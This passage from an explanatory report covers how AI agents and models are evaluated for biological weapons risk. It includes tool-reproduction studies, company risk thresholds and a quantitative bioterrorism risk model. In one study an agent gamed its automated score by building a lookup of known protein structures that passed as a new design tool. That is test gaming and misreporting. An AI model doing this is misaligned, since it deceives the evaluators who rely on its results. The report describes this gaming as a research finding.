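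Many of the seven models scored at or near 80% on the plain questions, with or without answers to choose from, but all seven did worse on the scenarios. Refusals explain part of the drop, since the researchers deliberately included some risk in the scenarios and the closed models often declined to answer. But models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse, so recognising when a project needs a tool is evidently harder than knowing what the tool does.

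The researchers then had the agents operate two biological tools on simple practice tasks. The agents had to navigate each tool's code, recognise what information it needed and run the tool. They could often do this, but most were not perfectly consistent, and their reliability varied with the protein. Failures often came from mistakes in handling data or in working without supervision.

Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they put in the request, to imitate users with different amounts of knowledge. More detail improved results on some tasks, but on one task many models seemed to do worse as the detail increased. The researchers' explanation is that the extra information did not address the mistakes the agents were making. For example, a biologist who knows a protein well may not guess that an agent needs help with a file.

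The researchers conclude that agents may make biological tools usable by non-experts. The study supports this only indirectly, because it included no non-experts. It covered the first steps of using a tool and did not test whether the agents could produce a useful new design, which the researchers recommend testing next. Because refusals were frequent, the results for closed models partly reflect their safeguards and may understate their capability.

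### Comparing agents with experts

RAND's study shows what agents can do but not how well a specialist would do on the same tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026), SecureBio's benchmark for agents, makes that comparison and finds that models already match or exceed expert performance on certain tasks. This result does not measure uplift, because an agent that outscores an expert may still be of little use to someone who cannot tell whether its output makes sense.

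Large AI companies already use ABC-Bench to test models before release. It suits that purpose because the expert work has to be done only once, and a company can then run a new model on the same tasks within days and compare it with the stored results. Testing this quickly requires tasks with results a computer can check, which leaves out much of what makes research difficult.

### Rebuilding a tool from its description

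Lee and colleagues gave agents existing tools. The ReproBAIT study, by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether agents could build such tools themselves. This matters because some developers describe a tool in a paper but keep its code and trained model private, to protect a business or to prevent misuse.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest designs small molecules and has never been released. The next proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape, and the most complex generates protein shapes. The last two are public. The agents were built on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T.

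Each agent worked for up to 12 hours on an isolated computer with one graphics processor and no internet. It received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. The researchers scored 72 attempts, three under each condition. A separate computer that the agents could not access ran the finished tools on hidden tests.

The score is the rebuilt tool's result as a percentage of the original tool's result on the same measure. The table gives the averages for Claude Opus 5, which did best of the agents that attempted the task honestly, but the costs are averages across all four agents.

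| Tool | Opus 5 with abstract | Opus 5 with full paper | Original code under the same limits | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules (never released) | 101.6% | 100.7% | Not available | $12.73 |
| Protein sequences | 101.0% | 109.5% | 89% | $19.22 |
| Protein shapes | 19.6% | 22.8% | 0% | $31.24 |

An agent can score above 100% without having built a better tool. The agents optimized for the measure being scored, while the original developers wanted a tool that was useful in many ways. For the small molecules, the measure was the share of outputs that were chemically valid. This is an easy standard to meet, since a valid molecule may do nothing of interest, and all four agents came within about two points of the original tool.

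The apparent success on the hardest tool was false. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 89.5% and 105.3% on all six attempts to rebuild it, which looked like a near-perfect copy. But when the researchers compared the resulting protein shapes with a public database, between 86% and 98% were almost identical to known proteins. The agent had built a program that looked up existing structures instead of generating new ones. A reader who saw only the automatic score would have thought that an agent had rebuilt a leading protein design tool for about $30.

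Opus 5's results on the same tool varied widely. With the full paper, it scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% in three attempts, an average of about 23%. The 60% score was doubtful because nearly every shape from that attempt lacked a structural feature common in natural proteins, which may have made a high score easier to get. The researchers did not count any attempt as a clear success.

This failure is weak evidence that the task is beyond current agents. The original developers' code also scored 0% when the researchers ran it for 12 hours, because that was much less training than the released tool had received. The researchers had not tuned the code for the shorter run, so a tuned version might have scored above 0%. A longer test could easily give a different result.

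The agents may also have remembered the public tools from their training. The researchers had another AI model search the records of each attempt for details that the agent had not been given. It flagged 24 of the 72 attempts, seven as clear cases and 17 as suggestive. Of all 24 flagged attempts, 17 involved the protein-sequence tool, which dates from 2022 and which many people have copied and discussed online. Only three involved the unreleased tool. Memory may therefore explain some of the agents' success with protein sequences, but how much is unknown.

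### What this means for restricting access

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping a tool's code private does not by itself keep others from getting its capabilities. They compare their results with OpenFold, a project in which dozens of academics retrained AlphaFold 2 from scratch. Reproducing a tool with an agent for a few tens of dollars is far easier, at least for simpler tools. Larger tools would cost much more to train, even if an agent wrote the code.

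The unreleased molecule tool is the most direct test of such a policy, because its code was never public and so could not have been in the agents' training data. But it was the simplest of the three tools and had the easiest measure of success. The study shows that agents can reproduce one function of one simple private tool, but it is much weaker evidence that they could copy a complex one today.

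Publishing less about a tool would not necessarily help much either. On the protein-sequence tool, the four agents averaged 92.2% with the full paper and 84.5% with only the abstract. If the agents already remembered some of the paper, it is hard to judge how much protection withholding the full text would give. On the other two tools, the extra text made no clear difference.

Training data may be a better thing to protect. Every agent in the study received the data it needed, so the study did not test whether agents could find or collect data themselves, as a copier might have to if a developer published a method but kept the data private. The researchers therefore recommend more work on controlling access to sensitive data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Guerra suggests tiers of access that would reserve the datasets most relevant to misuse for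 legitimate scientists. The same article notes that restricting public data could slow research.

A company could also train its agents to refuse such work. The researchers had planned to include Claude Fable 5 but dropped it because it refused the task. However, someone trying to copy a tool could have switched from a model that refused to another one with little loss in performance. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached 97.7% on its best attempt at the protein-sequence tool.

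Restrictions inside the tool have a similar weakness. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that such restrictions are unlikely to be enough on their own when capable agents operate the tool, and it recommends adding protections in the model, the harness and the surrounding computer systems. It also advises developers to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because the warning signs may be spread over many commands and files, with nothing suspicious in any single message.

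The same problem arises for AI-designed viruses. If agents can operate or rebuild the tools that design genomes, limiting who may use those tools will protect less than it appears to.

### From a design to something that works

A claim that an AI agent "can design proteins" may rest on one of three kinds of evidence. The agent may have operated a design tool correctly, which means only that the program ran and produced the right kind of output. It may have produced a plausible design, one that passes computer checks. Or a laboratory may have made the design and found that it works. RAND's practice tasks mostly provide the first kind. ReproBAIT's scores provide the second, since nobody made any of the molecules or proteins.

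Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) provides evidence of the third kind. It reports that two Claude models designed binders, which are proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. In medicine, binders can, for instance, block a molecule that contributes to a disease. Designing one has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its designs bound, depending on the setup, compared with 10% to 15% in typical design projects.

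*Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) reports that 95% of the designs could be produced as proteins and that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27%) bound to their targets. All 1,320 had been plausible enough to send to a laboratory, so a study without laboratory tests would have overstated the number of working designs almost fourfold.

For a scientist, the improvement is still substantial. At a success rate of 12.5%, a laboratory has to test eight designs on average to find one that binds, while at 27% it has to test fewer than four. However, the designs do not succeed or fail independently. If they did, with an average of 88 designs per target and a 27% chance for each, Claude would almost certainly have had at least one success against every target. It failed against one of the 15, so some targets are evidently much harder than others, and an average success rate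 is a poor guide to the result for a new target.

The comparison with typical projects is not a measure of uplift either, because those projects had other targets and other teams.

Designing a protein to do a chosen job is a general skill, so it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs and that Anthropic kept the work off its most capable model. A developer cannot simply remove the skill, since most of the people who would lose it are trying to make medicines, but it can decide who gets access and in which model.

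How much human direction an AI agent needs affects who could use the skill. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (October 2026) described a project in which an internal research model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic wrote with Citrini Research, a financial research firm. Two companies then tested 211 of the designs for binding. So few instructions suggest that the model did most of the design work itself, but specialists still made the proteins and measured the results.

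Binding is also only one property of a useful protein. An antivenom made from these designs would have to stop the toxin from acting, remain stable in the body and be safe for the patient, each of which would need its own tests. Someone with harmful aims would face a similar series of physical tests, and a good computer score would not replace any of them.

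## Deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold

Before releasing a model, a company has to decide which protections the model needs, even if the evidence is mixed. The model may have scored high on written tests, while a trial with novices was inconclusive and experts disagreed about how useful the model was. Large developers therefore set thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability at which they require stronger protections. Setting them early makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that a danger is acceptable once a product is ready for release.

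The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds and gives the date of each version, because companies often revise the documents that set them. Anthropic's wording comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model.

| Company and version | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | **CB-2:** the model can functionally replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
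| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | **High:** the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | **Critical:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | **CBRN uplift 1:** the model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds to expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |

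"CB" stands for chemical and biological, and "CBRN" adds radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is an example of the fixed-year baseline.

None of these thresholds contains a number. Each company has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, so two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions.

### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is present

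When the evidence is unclear, a company's decision also depends on whether it requires proof that a model is dangerous before adding protections or adds them unless it has ruled out the danger.

Suppose two companies both set their threshold at a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and their only evidence is the Active Site trial, with its 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The first company wants proof of danger, so it adds protections only if the whole interval lies above 2. The second wants to rule the danger out, so it adds protections unless the whole interval lies below 2. Because the interval includes 2, the second company adds protections and the first does not. If the threshold were a fivefold increase, both companies would agree that the model had not crossed it.

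The first rule puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, and the second puts it on the developer. The argument for the second rule is that failing to protect a dangerous model would do much more damage than protecting a safe one. If it would do 100 times as much, and the protections work, a company should add them whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous.

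The second rule also has drawbacks. Protections can block biologists doing legitimate work, and as models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have crossed the threshold. A company that follows the rule strictly may end up applying protections to every new model, and the threshold would then no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones.

Under either rule, the company usually runs most of the tests and judges the results. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger creates extra work and delay. They suggest that outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and RAND may deserve more trust, but these groups often don't get access to a model before its release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*,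 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

### The precautionary decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company had reserved these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not conclude that Opus 4 could do this, but it took on the burden of showing that the model could not, and said that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". It called its decision to apply the protections "precautionary and provisional".

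*System card* (Anthropic, 2025) lists the tests behind the decision, including question sets, longer virology tasks, expert red-teaming and a planning trial. In the trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using Claude. The internet-only plans scored 25% on average, and Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4, which implies an average score of about 63% with the model.

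These percentages are graders' scores for the quality of the plans. A score of 63% does not mean a plan has a 63% chance of working, because a single serious error can ruin an otherwise good plan. The scores therefore can't be compared with the ratios from laboratory trials, which are based on how many people finished a task.

Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would mean significant additional risk, and the result was about half that. Ho and Berg found this threshold hard to interpret, because a fivefold uplift from 25% would require a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have reached the threshold. There may be a good explanation, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the list of points that graders looked for. Withholding some of these details may keep dangerous information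 from attackers, but it is hard to see how the maximum score could help them.

Ho and Berg also criticised the evidence as a whole. The tests provided little evidence about manual skill and hardly examined whether an amateur could get into a suitable laboratory. Virologists consider laboratory access a major obstacle, since such laboratories are expensive and hard to assemble without anyone noticing. People who worry more about AI can reply that many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

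They concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in adding its protections. These conclusions are consistent only if the developer has to rule the danger out. If Anthropic had needed proof of danger before adding protections, the same evidence would have been a reason not to add them.

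Anthropic was criticized most heavily, but it had also disclosed the most, and readers can find the flaws in its standard only because it published one. It reported ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they ran any.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the argument in the Opus 4 system card, which said the company was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model. Anthropic had also funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. This partly addresses the complaint about missing laboratory evidence but doesn't explain the fivefold standard.

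### A new definition for novel weapons

By 2026 Anthropic routinely treated its strongest models as CB-1, and the harder decisions concerned novel weapons. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a new version of the company's policy from February 2026, which puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and more on the overall risk.

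Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The second category covered moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, that might create something far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give even well-resourced groups uplift in producing such weapons, but acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out help to a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic was evidently not applying the strict rule of May 2025 to novel weapons.

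Anthropic then changed the wording of its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes since February. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the change was already in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and that Anthropic called it a clarification.

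According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the possibility of significant uplift looks very much like crossing the threshold. A model that lets a team of experts finish a project in six months instead of twelve has significantly helped them, but it has not replaced anybody if they already had all the specialists they needed.

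A reasonable argument for the new wording is that almost any good research assistant helps a team of scientists significantly, so the old threshold might have applied to models that added little to the danger. Testers can also test for substitution more directly, by comparing people who use the model in place of a rare specialist with a team that has one. The main argument against the change is its timing, because a threshold that a company redefines as its models approach it gives outsiders less assurance than a fixed one.

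### Why Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions on biology, and Anthropic gives access to it only to organisations and people it has vetted.

For known weapons, the company said it was difficult to be fully confident that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but it treated the model as if it had. It described the remaining risk as "low, but still not negligible", up from "very low" in February.

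The judgment on novel weapons took more work, because the evidence pointed in different directions:

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (known weapons) | 0.81 and 0.87 | Exceeded (0.80) |
| Virology Capabilities Test (known weapons) | 58% | Exceeded (22.1%, the average expert) |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences (novel weapons) | Ahead of at least three quarters of 57 skilled people | Exceeded the lower of two |
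| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble (novel weapons) | Better than a specialised protein model used in a simple way | Exceeded |
| Biology experts' ratings of uplift | Median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 | No expert gave a 4, the level of a world-leading expert |

Anthropic regards automated tests as "necessary but not sufficient", because each covers a short, well-defined task, while a weapons programme would involve years of loosely defined work. On these tests alone, the model would appear close to the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it matched the top performers in the US job market on the RNA task, which used unpublished data that the model could not have memorised.

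Anthropic therefore relied mainly on what people reported after working with the model, and listed four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model rarely had original ideas. It recombined published knowledge well but kept returning to the same design, however people prompted it.
- Its strategic judgment was poor. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, gave over-optimistic plans, and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.
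- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found, although it almost never invented a study.
- It was badly calibrated on technical matters. It gave guesses as if they were firm figures and made plans that ignored the limits people had set, such as the number of staff.

These weaknesses matter for CB-2 because someone who needs the model to replace an expert can't check its work as an expert would. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward. Anthropic's science fellows also tried the exercise, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said they had needed their own expertise to get useful answers.

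In one exercise, however, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

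This test bears more directly on CB-2 than any of the others, and it suggests that a model can make up for much of a missing specialist's knowledge, at least in planning. But five teams are far too few to measure how much. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between two parts of a plan that the model had not flagged, and such details could decide whether a plan works.

Three things weaken the overall decision. Red-teamers generally used an earlier version of the model without its refusals, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in that version than in the released one, which it says modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompts and software also corrected some of the failures, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Finally, the experts disagreed widely. Two of the three chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the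 third gave it a zero. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also notes how much the decision depends on labor-intensive exercises. These are difficult for outsiders to repeat, and a different panel could plausibly have reached a different result.

Anthropic said it held its judgment "with some uncertainty". It applied to Mythos 5.1 the expanded restrictions on dual-use biology that it had introduced for the previous Mythos model, though it had classified neither as CB-2. The exact position of the threshold matters less when some protection is in place before the company thinks a model has crossed it.

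### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic again added the expanded restrictions. In July it had released Claude Opus 5 without them, though it also judged that model to be CB-1 but not CB-2.

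Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports its biological results at length in his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In another 16-hour exercise, teams worked on a research problem about viruses that infect bacteria. The graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Assuming eight-hour days, 15 days is 7.5 times as long as the teams had. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

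Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team of experts on these viruses. Anthropic found that the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing studies that were only superficially relevant and treating small variations on existing work as new.

The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2, because a model that helps people produce an unworkable plan quickly has not replaced an expert. The time savings are less certain than they look, since nobody repeated the work without the model and the figure of 15 days is the graders' guess. But if a later model were as fast and produced feasible plans, most of the case for placing it below CB-2 would be gone.

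### One OpenAI model and one Google model

Two months after Anthropic's May 2025 decision, OpenAI faced a similar one over ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software for its user. In the July 2025 system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High capability. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

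Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below the threshold so that it has time to prepare. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, could provide enough information about some stages of some weapons scenarios to reach the early-warning level. The company added safeguards as a precaution while it studied whether the model had reached the full threshold.

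An early-warning level makes such precautions part of the rules. A company that waits for the threshold itself and then can't interpret the results has to improvise, usually shortly before a release.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden advance

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but had little confidence in the method. He says the company gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better than the last, and then judges intuitively whether it has crossed a threshold. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but that at some point a model will advance suddenly or somebody will find a way around the weaknesses. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

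Comparing each model with the one before it hides gradual change. If six releases in a row each improve on the last by 15%, the sixth is about 2.3 times as capable as the starting point (1.15⁶). Comparing every model with a fixed reference, such as the panel of 57 people in the RNA task, would show the total improvement.

The second problem is that a model's weaknesses can disappear after its release. If better software or prompts could make up for poor judgment, a model that Anthropic had already cleared might cross the threshold without itself changing. The company found that such improvements helped somewhat with Mythos 5.1. A decision to clear a model because of its weaknesses therefore needs regular review while the model is in use.

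Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Reed and colleagues made the same complaint about three companies' reports in 2025. Anthropic could answer fairly simply by committing in advance to treat a model as CB-2 if, for example, a third of its experts rated it at the level of a world-leading expert, or if generalist teams using it matched specialist teams in a large enough exercise. It could still overrule the result, but it would have to explain why.

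In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomed the August report for disclosing a lot that Anthropic did not have to. But his doubts about the company's process are long-standing. When Opus 4.6 came out, he supported its release with ASL-3 protections in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but warned that the process behind the decision was "breaking down".

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Mowshowitz directly. Two months earlier, however, its Mythos 5.1 system card had conceded a related point, that short automated tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive. The company responded by relying more on reports from people who had used the model. That helps with weaknesses that a test can't measure, but it also leaves more to intuition, which Mowshowitz objects to.

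### A formal test of whether a model exceeds a threshold

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues proposed a more formal method, the Threshold Exceedance Criteria. They observe that companies' policies mostly set similar conditions for crossing a threshold: the users are not experts, the model helps them reliably, and its help is both expert-level and material. Under their method, researchers turn each condition into a criterion and write it down before a study begins. The criteria specify who may take part, which kinds of attack and stages of planning count, and how large an improvement has to be.

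The study then divides people into three groups. The first plans without the model on day one and revises the plan with it on day two. The second plans for one day without the model, and the third plans for one day with it. Comparing the groups' first-day plans shows whether the model helps people create a plan from scratch, which the researchers call generative uplift. Comparing the first group's two plans shows whether the model helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

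Experts score each stage of a plan without knowing which group the plan came from. Technical specialists judge whether the stage is accurate, complete and likely to work, and a separate panel judges practical matters such as whether the authorities would stop the plot. A model exceeds the main criterion only if the improvement over public tools is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

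The two kinds of uplift are worth distinguishing because they help different users. A model that is poor at inventing a plan may still be good at finding mistakes in one, which would help a skilled attacker more than a beginner. Anthropic's testers noticed something similar in Mythos 5.1, which readily corrected its plans when a user challenged them.

However, the comparison for revisionist uplift can't separate the model's help from the benefit of extra time, because nobody in the study revised a plan using only the internet. People usually improve a plan when they get a second day to work on it, with or without AI. If the average score rose from 4 to 6 out of 10, the model might account for all of the increase or very little of it. A fourth group that spent both days without the model would solve this.

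The method also requires proof that a danger is present. This makes it less cautious than the companies' decisions of 2025, because a study that fails to find a significant improvement may have been too small to detect one. Gupta and colleagues mention RAND's early study of attack planning, which had only 15 teams and found no significant difference (p = 0.64).

Researchers could adapt the method to allow three results instead of two. The company would treat the model as having crossed the threshold if the whole margin of error lay above it, and as not having crossed it if the whole margin lay below. Any other result would count as unresolved, and the company would have to say in advance whether it would then add protections, run a larger study or do both. Several of the decisions from 2025 and 2026 would probably have counted as unresolved.

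## Turning test results into an estimate of harm

A threshold decision determines which protections a model gets, but governments also want to know how much harm the model could cause without those protections. Estimating that harm takes more than a test score, because the probability of an attack over a given period, usually a year, also depends on how many people attempt one and how many of them the authorities stop.

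### A simple calculation and its limits

As an invented example, suppose that people attempt a biological attack 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and that 5% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successes is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year, or one a century on average. Now suppose that AI makes success 1.42 times as likely, which is the pooled estimate from the Active Site trial. The expected number rises to 0.0142 a year, or about one every 70 years. The trial's interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, gives a range of 0.0074 to 0.0262 successes a year.

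This multiplication is not justified for a real attack. The 1.42 describes one typical laboratory task, for which the researchers supplied the materials and nobody tried to stop the participants. An attack requires many tasks in a row, and the ratio for one is a poor estimate of the ratio for all of them. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, success on all three would be 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). In the trial, however, a slightly smaller share of the AI group than of the internet-only group completed all three core tasks.

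AI could also change the number of attempts, which a laboratory trial does not measure. If AI gave more people the confidence to try, and attempts rose to 0.3 a year, the expected number of successes would be 0.0213 a year. If a company's monitoring instead helped the police stop half of the plotters before they began, the expected number would be 0.0071, which is lower than without AI.

The range is also much too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 0.2 attempts a year and the 5% were known exactly. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 0.02 to 2 a year, the range would run from 0.00074 to 0.262, and the top would be about 350 times the bottom instead of 3.5 times.

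### The GovAI model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, sets out a fuller model. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. States, larger groups and other kinds of biological attack would need separate estimates.

The model multiplies six inputs. Four of them differ between three groups of people:

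| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who could also manage the rest of an attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Rate of trying, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
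| **Chance of an attack in a year (the four multiplied)** | **0.60%** | **0.16%** | **0.05%** |

Some of Righetti's tables label the third row as people "caught or stopped", but its definition and the arithmetic fit the share of people who succeed.

The three groups' annual probabilities of an attack add up to about 0.8%. The fifth input is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, which Righetti puts at about 20%. That makes the annual probability of such an epidemic about 0.16%. The sixth input is the number of deaths in such an epidemic, about 2.5 million.

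Righetti's published results come from a simulation, so they differ slightly from these products. A computer picked a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplied the values and repeated this 100,000 times. The middle result for an epidemic was 0.15% a year, and 90% of the results lay between 0.02% and 1.4%.

The evidence for the inputs varies in quality. The number of people comes largely from American statistics on education and wealth, scaled up to the world. No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so Righetti estimated the rate of attempts mostly from reference classes (sets of comparable past events) and gave less weight to a survey of forecasters. The number of deaths is based on natural epidemics since 1600. The 20% comes largely from private conversations with experts, because the survey answers on it were split between two opposing views.

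Righetti then asks what would change if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of graduates who can complete the whole laboratory procedure within three months. In the second, graduates write attack plans with AI, and an expert panel scores the plans an average of 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

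In this scenario, which assumes no additional safeguards, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti puts the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using an American government value for a human life.

No published trial has shown the ten-point gain, though the Active Site trial used models from 2025.

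### Which assumptions matter most

In this scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are much less likely to try. The PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk before AI, although they are by far the smallest group, and the graduates account for about 60% of the risk afterwards.

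Part of the increase comes from more people trying, rather than from greater skill. Righetti assumes that twice as many graduates and other people would try if they knew that AI had made success more likely. Without that assumption, multiplying the inputs gives about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%, so roughly two fifths of the scenario's risk depends on this guess about motives.

Sceptics would dispute that guess. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the predicted threats are worst-case speculation. But if AI made biological weapons cheaper and more reliable, terrorists would have less reason to avoid them.

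Another assumption may make the estimate too low. Righetti leaves the third row of the table unchanged, even though AI writes much better attack plans in this scenario. He reasons that people who needed AI to succeed in the laboratory would be less able, on average, than those who managed without it, and that this roughly cancels the benefit of better plans. If it didn't, and the 26% doubled, the annual probability would be about 2%.

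The effects of the assumptions also compound. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only their rate of trying was raised, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both brought the figure above 100,000. A laboratory trial can help estimate only the success rate, so even a perfect trial would leave a large part of the estimate uncertain.

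### Rare events and very large harms

Fifty years without such an epidemic is unsurprising under either estimate, so we can't tell from history which is right. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 93% if the true probability were 0.15% a year, and 59% if it were 1.05%.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They think the bigger difficulty is that analysts have not imagined many possible disasters, and so cannot assign them probabilities. They propose developing catastrophic scenarios systematically and combining them with quantitative analysis. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the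 same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The estimate of deaths depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the methods Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

The estimate also depends on whether an analyst reports the middle result or the average. Righetti's 2,000 deaths a year is the middle result of the simulation, with 90% of results between 146 and 35,000. A few very high results pull the average well above the middle. If the results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape when uncertain numbers are multiplied, the average is about 8,000, four times the published figure.

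A government that wants to compare this risk with others, such as natural pandemics, should generally use the average, because it counts the worst outcomes in full. But the average depends most on the outcomes we know least about. In Righetti's second scenario, AI also helps to discover dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

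### Disagreement among experts

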